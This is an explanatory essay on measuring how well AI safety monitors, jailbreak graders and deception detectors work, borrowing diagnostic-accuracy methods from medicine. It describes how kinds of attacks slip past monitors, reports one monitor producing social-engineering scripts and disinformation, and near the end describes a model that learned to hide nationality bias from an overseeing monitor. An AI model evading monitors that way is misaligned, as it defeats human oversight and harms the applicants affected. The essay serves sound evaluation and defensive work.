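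Some results point the other way. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* pools studies of AI systems that look for dying bone in the hip. Systems tested against healthy controls had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 93%, compared with 95% and 96% for those tested against controls with other diseases. The systems and studies differed, so this doesn't prove that controls with other diseases are easier to distinguish from patients with osteonecrosis, but it does suggest that published figures shouldn't be corrected by simply dividing their odds ratios by three.

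*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that when doctors take a test developed in a high-risk group and use it in a low-risk one, its sensitivity typically falls and its specificity rises. Similarly, a monitor's false positive rate could be higher on a benchmark full of hard negatives than on everyday traffic. Spectrum bias can therefore make a monitor look better or worse than it is, and the direction may differ between attacks and harmless prompts.

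### Google DeepMind's cyber-misuse probes

Kramár and colleagues make this visible because they report results separately for nine groups of prompts. Four groups are harmless:

- Ordinary prompts. In the final test these are all coding requests, from a different Google product than the training traffic.
- Short hard negatives, which cybersecurity experts chose and labelled. A typical one asks how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software.
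- Multi-turn hard negatives, which are synthetic conversations about security that never become malicious.
- Long harmless prompts, which are coding requests padded with whole code repositories to more than 900,000 tokens on average.

The five groups of attacks include short requests, multi-turn conversations that gradually turn malicious, and harmful requests placed before, after or inside a mass of code. For the public jailbreaks, the researchers applied a list of known tricks, such as adding a suffix, to the short attacks. For the automated red-team prompts, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to work each short attack into a story, and a grading model checked that the response was still harmful. (Red-teaming means testing a system by playing the attacker.)

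The table compares three monitors. The selected probe averages scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. The mean linear probe, a simple design, averages scores over the whole text. The third is a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Group | Selected probe | Mean linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
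| Short hard negatives | 6.71% | 11.41% | 14.09% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 11.48% | 8.20% | 19.67% |
| Long | 1.23% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short | 8.58% | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Long | 3.03% | 99.13% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn | 26.25% | 63.32% | 13.51% |
| Public jailbreaks | 2.41% | 70.48% | 8.74% |
| Automated red-team | 42.46% | 47.56% | 20.65% |

The mean linear probe performs only slightly worse than the selected probe on short attacks, but it misses nearly every long attack, and the short-attack results give no sign of this failure.

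A monitor's overall sensitivity is an average over the kinds of attack it meets. If a share $p_k$ of attacks is of kind $k$, and the monitor catches a share $Se_k$ of that kind, then

$$Se = \sum_k p_k\,Se_k$$

The monitor determines the $Se_k$, but the attackers (or whoever assembles the benchmark) determine the $p_k$. Here is what the three monitors' sensitivities would be under different mixes:

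| Mix of attacks | Selected probe | Mean linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 91.4% | 86.3% | 91.4% |
| 90% short, 10% red-team | 88.0% | 82.9% | 90.2% |
| Half short, half red-team | 74.5% | 69.4% | 85.4% |
| Half short, half long | 94.2% | 43.6% | 92.7% |
| Equal shares of all five | 83.5% | 41.2% | 88.5% |

Each monitor is the same in every row, yet the selected probe's sensitivity ranges from 74.5% to 94.2% and the mean linear probe's from 41.2% to 86.3%. The ranking also changes. The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash tie on short attacks, Flash ranks higher once red-team prompts are added, and the probe ranks higher when half the attacks are long.

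Pooling all 20,495 test attacks would give another estimate of the selected probe's sensitivity, about 96%. This estimate is high because 17,108 of the attacks are public jailbreaks, on which the probe does best. Those jailbreaks are also variants of the same short attacks, so they provide much less information than 17,108 independent attacks would.

An attack can be hard for one monitor to catch and easy for another. Disguising a short attack with a public jailbreak made it easier for the selected probe to catch, perhaps because the tricks leave odd-looking text behind, but it raised the mean linear probe's miss rate from 14% to 70%. Attacks therefore can't be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, the way tumours can be ranked by size, and a developer can't build a fair test set just by adding "harder" items.

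Testing on attacks alone would also be a mistake. One of the other probes that Kramár and colleagues tried caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts.

### Hard negatives and over-refusal test sets

The same arithmetic applies to false positives. If all harmless traffic were like the ordinary prompts, the selected probe would wrongly flag 0.7% of it. If 10% were short hard negatives, the figure would be 1.3%, and at a security firm where half the prompts were hard negatives it would be 3.7%.

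An average false positive rate over all users doesn't show which users get the false alarms. People who defend networks routinely write hard negatives, harmless prompts that resemble attacks. At a 6.71% false positive rate, a defender who sends 20 of these a day would get about 1.3 false alarms a day, while a programmer who sends 20 ordinary prompts a day would get one a week. When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they gave a false alarm on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, a missed attack 5 and a false alarm on a hard negative 2. They consider occasional false alarms on hard negatives acceptable. That may be reasonable for a company with many ordinary users, but a security firm choosing a monitor for its own staff would surely want different weights.

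The hard-negative results are also rather imprecise because their test sets appear to be small, whereas the ordinary set has 33,132 prompts. The 6.71% rate for short hard negatives would fit 10 false alarms in about 149 items, and the 11.48% rate for multi-turn ones would fit 7 in about 61. The 95% confidence intervals would then run from about 4% to 12% for the short items and from about 6% to 22% for the multi-turn ones, so the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

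Some public test sets, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, consist largely of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A system that reacts to words instead of meaning can misjudge a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, for example. Researchers built these sets to measure over-refusal, the tendency of chat models to refuse harmless requests, but developers can also run a monitor on them.

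Passing an over-refusal test means little unless the monitor also catches attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open monitors, including a community version of the original Llama Guard. The Llama Guard version correctly allowed 99.4% of harmless prompts, the best result of the ten, but caught only 4.5% of harmful ones. The other monitors wrongly flagged roughly 3% to 36% of harmless prompts. Those rates would probably have been higher on hard negatives (harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones), because most of the harmless prompts in the test were ordinary conversations.

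### Dataset shortcuts

Spectrum bias concerns how difficult the test items are. A monitor can also score well because the attacks and the harmless prompts came from different sources and therefore look different.

If all the harmless examples in a benchmark are office emails and all the attacks are role-play scenarios, a classifier can get a perfect score by recognising emails. The medical equivalent is a cancer study in which every patient's blood came from one hospital and every control's from another. A test could then succeed by detecting differences in how the hospitals store samples.

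*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained probes on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in emails or web pages for an AI agent to read. Fomin merged two nearly identical datasets, leaving 17. Six of these contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so knowing which of those eleven datasets a prompt came from was enough to know whether it was malicious.

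In the usual procedure, called cross-validation, researchers shuffle the prompts from all the datasets together, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing. Fomin compared this with leaving out one dataset at a time. The probe trains on 16 datasets and is tested on the seventeenth, and the process repeats until each dataset has been left out once.

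A probe on activations from Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out, a difference of 8.4 percentage points. The probe ranked a random harmless prompt above a random attack in about one of every 250 pairs under cross-validation, and in about one of every 11 when the dataset was new. Across four guarded models, cross-validation inflated the AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

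The average combines datasets with very different results. Six of them came with an official test set, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a dataset used in training with accuracy when the entire dataset was left out of training. The gap was 1.2 points for one dataset and 25.4 for another. It was not limited to the all-malicious and all-harmless datasets, since it averaged 12.5 points across five datasets with a real mixture of both.

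To look for the shortcuts themselves, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into a larger number of more interpretable features. A classifier given these features could name the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. A second measure, called retention, compared the weight $w_j$ that the probe gave to feature $j$ with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ after training without dataset $i$, and took the worst case:

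$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature is informative about attacks in general, removing one dataset should barely change its weight, so $r_j$ will be close to 1. If the weight collapses or changes sign, the feature was useful only because of that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts in this sense, depending on the model. Standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and balancing the classes, didn't close the gap.

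The 8.4 points may reflect more than shortcuts. Leaving out a dataset may also remove the only examples of a certain kind of attack, so the probe does badly because that kind is new to it. The 0.912 also pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. A score of 0.6 from one needn't mean the same as 0.6 from another, which can lower the pooled AUROC even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. The gaps in accuracy on single datasets avoid the pooling problem, and some are large, so the basic finding still holds.

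### Memorised test data

A public benchmark's prompts may also end up in training data, and a monitor trained on them can score higher than it would on new prompts. The antibodies in a blood test aren't trained on patients, so medicine has no exact counterpart. The closest is overfitting, in which researchers tune a test to the quirks of a small group of patients and its accuracy falls in the next group. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer*, a 2026 review, lists overfitting and spectrum bias among the reasons that promising cancer markers fail.

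Young looked for signs of memorisation by splitting the 1,445 test prompts into 1,300 from public collections and 145 written for the study. All the monitors did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones.

This comparison is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because it changes several things besides whether the prompts are new. The most obvious is the balance of harmful and harmless prompts. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts are harmless, compared with about 500 of the 1,300 public ones. A monitor that never flagged anything would therefore score about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of 31 points without any memorisation.

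This seems to account for most of the gap in some reported cases. Llama Guard 3 8B's overall score fell from 51.1% on public prompts to 24.8% on new ones. Its overall results imply that it caught about 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its ability to spot harmful prompts may not have changed at all.

The balance of the two sets, however, explains very little of Qwen3Guard's fall. By the same calculation, its sensitivity is about 90% on the public prompts and between 29% and 36% on the new ones. This drop is far larger than the margin of error on the new set, which is about 8 points.

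It is less clear why this happened. The public prompts are mostly blunt, such as a request for a script that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The new ones often have a professional pretext, such as a caller who claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database. The monitors made errors on 96.8% of the prompts with a business pretext. Qwen3Guard may have memorised the public prompts, or the new ones may have been harder. Some readers might not consider the vendor question harmful, although the annotators agreed well with one another. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination, and that someone writing new attacks may favour styles they expect to succeed.

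Young nevertheless proposes that the ability to generalise should replace overall accuracy as the main measure of a monitor. That would be a mistake if it meant choosing the monitor with the smallest drop. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it caught only half of all harmful prompts and misclassified a third of the harmless ones. A monitor that flagged prompts at random would have no drop. The main measure should be performance on the new prompts, with sensitivity and specificity reported separately.

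### Telling the three problems apart

Spectrum bias, dataset shortcuts and memorised test data all make a monitor do well on a benchmark and poorly in later use, but they need different remedies. A secret test set prevents memorisation, but it will still give inflated results if its prompts are as easy to classify as the public ones. Adding subtle attacks and harmless prompts that resemble attacks reduces spectrum bias, but if they all come from one source with a distinctive format, the monitor may learn the format.

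Evaluators can check for memorisation by writing new prompts to the same instructions as the old benchmark, so that only their newness differs. If accuracy is lower on the new prompts, the monitor (or its developer) has probably adapted to the old ones. Developers can adapt to a test without training on any of its items, by choosing the version of a monitor that scores best on it. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of each probe, with different random starting points, and chose the copy with the best score on separate validation data. For one design, the chosen copy had a test loss of 0.025, while the copy that did best on the test had 0.019. Had they chosen by test score, they would have reported a loss about a quarter lower through luck alone.

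To check whether a monitor relies on shortcuts, developers can test it on prompts from datasets that weren't used in training. Fomin found an AUROC of 0.997 on prompts that were left out of the probe's training but came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so memorising individual prompts can't explain the high score. Developers can also rewrite attacks and harmless prompts into one common format and see whether accuracy drops, though the rewriting might change what the prompts mean.

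Researchers can test how much a result depends on the spectrum by removing the borderline items. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* does this with a random sample of the population tested for Covid antibodies, dropping the 241 samples with intermediate results on a reference assay and reanalysing the 615 clear-cut ones. A monitor's developer could do the same with the exchanges that human graders found difficult. If accuracy rises steeply without them, the reported accuracy depends heavily on how many such exchanges the benchmark includes.

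### Rejecting and comparing monitors

Despite its faults, a case-control study can rule out bad monitors with little effort. If a monitor misses most blunt requests for malware, evaluators can reject it without sampling real traffic. The community version of Llama Guard, with its 4.5% sensitivity, failed at this stage. The mean linear probe in effect failed too, at least for any product that accepts long documents.

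These studies can also reveal unexpected failures before a monitor is deployed. Young found that two of the ten monitors sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nvidia's Nemotron Safety 8B did this in 13.6% of its responses, and its answers included social engineering scripts and ready-to-publish disinformation.

Passing such a study proves much less than failing it, as the CEA test showed.

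The design's other strength is in comparing monitors on identical items. Suppose monitor A gets 360 of 400 prompts right and monitor B gets 342. If they had read different prompts, a difference of this size would fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. But they read the same ones, so the researcher can ignore every prompt on which both were right or both were wrong. McNemar's test, which Young used, looks only at the disagreements. If $b$ is the number of prompts that only A got right and $c$ the number that only B got right, then

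$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

With $b = 30$ and $c = 12$, this gives 7.7. If the monitors were equally accurate, a value this large would occur by chance in only about one in 180 comparisons. Someone comparing many monitors needs a stricter standard. Ten monitors make 45 pairs, so Young required a probability below about 0.001, which monitor A's lead would not meet.

Testing monitors on the same prompts ensures that none gets an easier set, but the result still depends on the mix of prompts. A different mix can reverse it, as happened with the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It's therefore more useful to run the paired comparison separately for each kind of attack and each kind of harmless prompt. A developer whose users upload whole code repositories can then look at the results for long prompts, and one whose users are security analysts can look at the results for hard negatives.

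## Studies of the labels used as the right answer

An accuracy study compares a monitor's flags with labels that record which exchanges are really harmful. If a label is wrong, the study can count a correct flag as a false alarm, or count a harmless exchange that the monitor rightly let through as a missed attack. Medical researchers call labels with such errors an imperfect reference standard. For monitors, the labels increasingly come from a grader, a language model that reads a finished exchange and labels it harmful or harmless.

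### How wrong labels hide a good monitor

Suppose 10,000 exchanges include 1,000 harmful ones, and a monitor flags exactly those 1,000. A grader labels all 1,000 correctly but also labels 10% of the 9,000 harmless exchanges as harmful, so its labels have 90% specificity. The study then has 1,900 exchanges labelled harmful, of which the monitor flagged 1,000, so the monitor appears to have a sensitivity of 53% even though it made no errors.

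Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, got the same figure when they simulated tests of AI systems that read medical scans, with a language model extracting the labels from radiologists' reports. (Their abstract gives the label specificity as 95%, but that would make the apparent sensitivity 69%.)

In general, let the monitor have sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$, let the labels have sensitivity $a$ and specificity $b$, and let $\pi$ be the prevalence. If the monitor and the grader make their mistakes independently, then

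$$Se_{\text{measured}} = \frac{Se\,a\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-b)(1-\pi)}{a\,\pi + (1-b)(1-\pi)}$$

The denominator is everything labelled harmful, and the numerator is the part of it that the monitor flags. For a perfect monitor and labels that miss nothing, this reduces to

$$Se_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-b)(1-\pi)}$$

which is the positive predictive value of the labels. The table gives the result for several combinations.

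| Prevalence | Labels 99% specific | Labels 95% specific | Labels 90% specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 91% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 53% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 1% |

Labels that are 99% specific have almost no effect on a monitor's measured sensitivity when half the benchmark is attacks. When one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, the same labels make a perfect monitor appear about 9% sensitive. In 10,000 exchanges, 10 are harmful and about 100 harmless ones are labelled harmful, so the monitor correctly flags only 10 of the roughly 110 labelled harmful. A developer who moves from a benchmark to real traffic could easily conclude that the monitor had got much worse, when only the prevalence of harmful exchanges had changed.

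The opposite mistake, labelling a harmful exchange as harmless, matters much less when harm is rare. If 10% of exchanges are harmful and the labels miss a tenth of them but never mislabel a harmless one, a perfect monitor still has a measured sensitivity of 100%, and its measured specificity falls only to 98.9%. Chavoshi and colleagues found that the problem reverses when 90% of cases have the disease. Labels that miss a tenth of those cases then reduce a perfect system's measured specificity to 53%.

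### How often automated graders are wrong

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, measured the errors of its own grader. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight open models on 264 hazardous requests, asked plainly and then disguised with known jailbreaks. A group of language models checks each response for a refusal, decodes it if necessary, and scores how far it endorses the harmful act and how far it helps someone carry it out. This grader passed 16.4% of the hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as hazardous. It was the best of the candidates MLCommons tried, and had been tuned to miss few hazardous responses while accepting more false alarms.

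Even these error rates may be too low. They come from 859 responses labelled by people, and MLCommons used the same responses to choose the grader, which favours whichever candidate happened to do well on them. The human labels are also less reliable than they look, because nine reviewers labelled only the first 40 responses and one person labelled the other 819. The nine reviewers agreed well on the final verdict (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on endorsement (0.54) and help (0.63).

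Other graders do better on other material. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six published graders on two sets of responses with human labels. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed jailbreaks as successes. The grader from JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the second set. A grader that called every response in that set a failure would score 77.9%, because only 73 of the 330 responses were successful jailbreaks.

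When the JailbreakBench grader labelled a response a successful jailbreak, it was right 64.7% of the time. If a developer used its labels as the right answer, a monitor that matched the human labels perfectly would appear to catch only 64.7% of successful jailbreaks. The grader's overall count was more accurate. The published figures imply that it counted about 85 successes when there were 73, because its misses partly cancelled out its false alarms. A grader can therefore be good enough to estimate how often jailbreaks succeed and still be a poor reference standard for a monitor, because validating a monitor requires the right label on each exchange.

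*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) found a worse failure in small graders that researchers run on their own computers. Eight graders labelled the same 900 responses from each of two models as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. On one model's responses, Llama 3.1 8B never used the compliance label, yet it agreed with the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of them. Labelling every response a refusal would have given about 72% agreement, because most of them were refusals. On the other model's responses, the measured compliance rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% depending on the grader.

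The small graders mostly mislabelled compliant answers as evasion, especially when the harmful content was presented as fiction or history. Their instructions described evasion partly in terms of fiction and educational overviews, so they may have reacted to the style of the answer. The study didn't test yes-or-no instructions or classifiers trained for the task, which may not fail this way. The reference grader also undercounted compliance. It gave a rate of 16.5%, while human annotators found about 27% for the same set of responses, though they read only 99. Bin Safi suggests reporting how often each grader used each label. This takes almost no work and makes it easy to spot a grader that never used "compliance".

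### Disagreement between experts

Replacing the graders with experts does not eliminate disagreement. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked three security experts to rate 430 requests for a proof of concept, a demonstration that a software flaw is real. The four-level scale measures how little work would remain to turn a correct answer into an attack, from an answer that only triggers the bug (level 1) to one that is practically a working attack (level 4). Pairs of experts gave the same rating 52.5% of the time. When the researchers reduced the scale to safe (levels 1 and 2) and risky (levels 3 and 4), agreement rose to 82.4%.

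As with repeated runs of a monitor, the experts' average error rate must be at least half their disagreement rate, assuming there is a right answer. Here that minimum is 8.8%. A monitor that copied one expert perfectly would agree with another about 82% of the time. If a developer reports 95% accuracy against one expert's labels on requests like these, the monitor may have learned that expert's habits.

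Annotators agree more when the question is simpler. Two annotators for *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety test set, only had to decide whether prompts were harmful, and they agreed on 94.4% of 500 prompts. In *FUSE* (2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety agreed fairly well on whether responses were harmful, with a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model grader ranked the responses in roughly the same order as the specialists but scored them 18.4 points higher for harm on average. A threshold that suits the specialists' scores would therefore be too low for the grader's.

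Some disagreement is about policy, and more expertise will not remove it. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) argue in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that no single answer is correct about which biology requests a model should refuse. The 16 set-ups they tested refused between 7% and 74% of tasks adapted from published research. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) make the label depend on who is asking in *BioTIER*. Of their 542 prompts, a model should refuse 249 to all ordinary users, answer 144 for everyone, and answer the other 149 only for verified researchers. A monitor that correctly flags one of those 149 on a public chatbot could therefore be wrong to flag it in a virology laboratory.

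Small labeling decisions can also change the results. In Bin Safi's study, one grader had to classify responses that explained how to protect card data when the request was for how to steal it. Counting these and similar responses as evasions instead of refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a grader's error rates are known, they can be used to correct its totals. Let $\theta$ be the true share of unsafe responses, $q_1$ the grader's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The share that the grader calls unsafe is then

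$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models.

The MLCommons grader has $q_1 = 0.836$ and $q_0 = 0.621$. Suppose it calls 45% of a model's responses unsafe. Then

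$$\theta = \frac{0.45 + 0.621 - 1}{0.621 + 0.836 - 1} = \frac{0.071}{0.457} \approx 15.5\%$$

Of 1,000 responses, about 155 would be unsafe, and the grader would flag 130 of those. It would also flag 320 of the 845 safe responses, so about seven in ten of its flags would be wrong.

Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The usual 95% confidence intervals around uncorrected rates hardly ever contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

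The correction can also give impossible answers. If a grader flags 37.9% of safe responses, and flags unsafe ones at least as often, it should flag at least 37.9% of any collection. But Maple and colleagues report overall unsafe rates of 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks, which the formula turns into −59% and −42%. The measured error rates therefore don't apply to the benchmark's own responses. Under the same assumption, the grader's false positive rate on the jailbreak responses can't be above 18.65%, about half the measured figure.

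A likely explanation is that the 859 human-labelled responses, which came from only 15 requests and a different set of models, were harder to grade than those in the benchmark. If so, spectrum bias also affected the study of the grader. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise. They rely more on comparing models under the same grader, which works only if the grader errs equally on all of them.

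*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such comparisons can rank models in the wrong order. The correction divides by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, so a small $J$ magnifies any error in the other numbers. When Gemma 4 31B graded answers to biology exam questions, $J$ was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. In one biology comparison, applying the same error rates to both models gave a confident result that the less accurate model was better. These were exam answers, but the same arithmetic applies to grading harmful ones.

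Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that avoids the division. People label a random sample of the responses, and the researcher subtracts the difference between the grader's unsafe rate and theirs in that sample from the grader's rate on all responses. If the grader calls 45% of all responses unsafe and its rate in the sample is 29.5 points higher than the human rate, the estimate is 15.5%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this gives less variable estimates than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues note that it is biased if the share of unsafe responses in the labelled sample differs from the share in the rest. Rogan-Gladen still works in that case if the grader's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference therefore suits a fresh random sample, while Rogan-Gladen suits an older labelled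 set whose responses are as hard to grade as the new ones.

If the grader is poor enough, neither the Rogan-Gladen estimate nor prediction-powered inference is more precise than the human labels alone. Suppose people label 859 randomly chosen responses and find 15.5% unsafe, and a grader with the MLCommons error rates labels an unlimited number more. The 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points with Rogan-Gladen, 3.4 with prediction-powered inference, and 2.4 with the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on human preferences between chatbots and found none good enough for the Rogan-Gladen estimate to beat human labels alone, though one was good enough on an easier task.

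A developer can correct a monitor's measured sensitivity by applying the Rogan-Gladen formula separately to flagged and unflagged exchanges. In the example with 1,000 harmful exchanges, this brings the perfect monitor from 53% back to 100%. The correction requires the grader to have the same error rates in both groups, and at low prevalence the developer must know those rates very accurately. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 is harmful and the labels are 99% specific, but the developer believes they are 99.1% specific. The corrected sensitivity of a perfect monitor is then about 50%. Estimating a 99% specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would take roughly 38,000 harmless exchanges with trusted labels. It would be far easier to have people recheck the roughly 110 exchanges in 10,000 that the grader labelled harmful, although this would not catch any harmful exchanges that the grader had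 missed.

### Incorporation bias

A good monitor looks worse than it is when its mistakes are unrelated to the grader's, but a monitor can look better than it is if both make the same mistakes. Medical researchers call this second error incorporation bias when the test result helps decide who has the disease. For example, a blood test for heart failure will look accurate if the cardiologists who make the final diagnosis rely on its result.

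The monitor from the first section, which flags 90 of 100 harmful exchanges and 495 of 9,900 harmless ones, illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a grader labels 90 of the harmful exchanges and 99 of the harmless ones as harmful. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, the monitor flags about 86 of those 189 exchanges, a measured sensitivity of 45%. If the monitor was trained on the grader's labels and reproduces all the grader's mistakes, it flags all 189, a measured sensitivity of 100%, though its true sensitivity is 90% in both cases.

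This can happen without anyone copying a monitor's flags into the answer key. For example, a company may use one large model to label both the training data and the test data, in which case the monitor's score measures how well it imitates that model. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) labels prompts by majority vote of five automated judges. If someone built a monitor from one of those judges and tested it on these prompts, its own vote would decide the label whenever the other four split evenly, so it would always be scored as correct on those prompts.

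Rechecking labels can also bias the results in the monitor's favor. Researchers sometimes review only the exchanges where the monitor and the labels disagree, since those seem most likely to contain errors. Each review either keeps the label or changes it to match the monitor, so the monitor's score can rise but not fall. This method misses mistakes that the monitor and the labels share. Researchers could estimate how common these are by also reviewing a random sample of the agreements.

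A grader and its test data are also connected, though more loosely, when the same people design both, because both may reflect one idea of what counts as a successful jailbreak. Each of Mu's two datasets came from the developers of one of the six graders. JADES did best on both, including the one its developers hadn't made, so having shared developers probably doesn't explain its lead. As a precaution, MLCommons excluded the models used in its grader from the models it tested.

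### Blinded reading, adjudication panels and latent class models

Medical researchers guard against incorporation bias by blinding, which means that whoever decides the diagnosis doesn't know the result of the test under study. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, blinded its human raters to the existing label, the automated score, each other's judgments and which model had produced the output.

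Blinding works only if the material doesn't reveal the monitor's result. When a monitor cuts answers off, a reader who sees half a sentence can guess that the monitor intervened. To avoid this, the developer would have to rerun the guarded model with the monitor switched off and have people read the complete answer. Blinding also can't prevent a reader and a monitor from being misled by the same thing, such as alarming vocabulary in a harmless question.

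Adjudication panels guard against mistakes by individual readers. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), two technical and two operational experts rated each plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack without knowing whether an AI model had helped write it. Another expert joined when two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale.

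A panel is most useful when its members make different mistakes. If the three experts in *CyberDualEval* erred independently and equally often, their 82.4% agreement would imply that each misclassified about 10% of requests, and a majority vote would misclassify only 2.7%. Some requests are probably hard for everyone, which would make the improvement smaller. Rules for settling disagreements can also give one person extra influence. When an average fell exactly between two levels, Saebo and colleagues rounded towards the most senior expert's rating. Marshall and colleagues instead required consensus before including a prompt, which makes the labels more trustworthy but may leave out the borderline prompts that are hardest for a monitor.

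Latent class models try to do without a right answer. They treat the true state of each exchange as hidden and estimate it from the pattern of verdicts. With three graders, each exchange gets one of eight patterns, from three passes to three flags. If $y_k$ is 1 when grader $k$ flags an exchange and 0 when it doesn't, the model says that

$$P(y_1,y_2,y_3) = \pi\prod_{k=1}^{3} Se_k^{\,y_k}(1-Se_k)^{1-y_k} + (1-\pi)\prod_{k=1}^{3}(1-Sp_k)^{y_k}Sp_k^{\,1-y_k}$$

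With three graders, the seven unknowns are the prevalence and each grader's sensitivity and specificity. The eight pattern frequencies add up to 1, so only seven are independent, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns. Two graders would give three independent frequencies for five unknowns, which isn't enough without further assumptions.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the graders err independently once the true state is fixed. Language models trained on similar data may well make the same errors. Suppose a set of 10,000 exchanges contains 100 harmful ones, 500 hard negatives and 9,400 ordinary harmless ones, and three graders each flag 90% of the harmful exchanges, 90% of the hard negatives and 1% of the rest. The latent class model will fit the results perfectly by grouping the hard negatives with the harmful exchanges. It will estimate a prevalence of 6% and a specificity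 of 99% for every grader, when the true figures are 1% and about 94.5%. The researcher can't detect this error from the fit, and adding a fourth grader with the same weakness won't help.

Saebo and colleagues tested their labels without relying on agreement between graders, by giving two AI agents working proofs of concept and asking them to build full attacks. With level 4 proofs of concept, the agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 of 27 without them. At level 3, its successes rose from 14 to 17 of 24, and at level 1 there were no successes on the nine tasks that lacked a reference attack. The experts' ratings therefore reflect real differences in how useful the proofs of concept are for building attacks, even though two experts chose the same level only about half the time.

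## Studies of deception detectors

A person grading a suspected jailbreak can usually find the evidence in the exchange itself. Deception is harder to grade because a lying model and an honest one may produce identical transcripts, for example when both deny having a hidden goal and only one of them has one. The target condition is a state of the model, and researchers have no test that can confirm it the way a biopsy can confirm cancer.

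### What a label has to establish

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To label a case, a researcher therefore has to know what the model believes and what it intends. They say a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour. An animal's goal is usually easy to guess, so researchers can infer its beliefs from its actions. This is harder with a language model because its goals are as uncertain as its beliefs, and a chatbot can act only by producing more text.

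Conditioned responses can look like strategic deception. A dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A harder case is a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not detect. This could be a plan or just a habit, and researchers would need further experiments to find out, changing the circumstances and observing what the model does.

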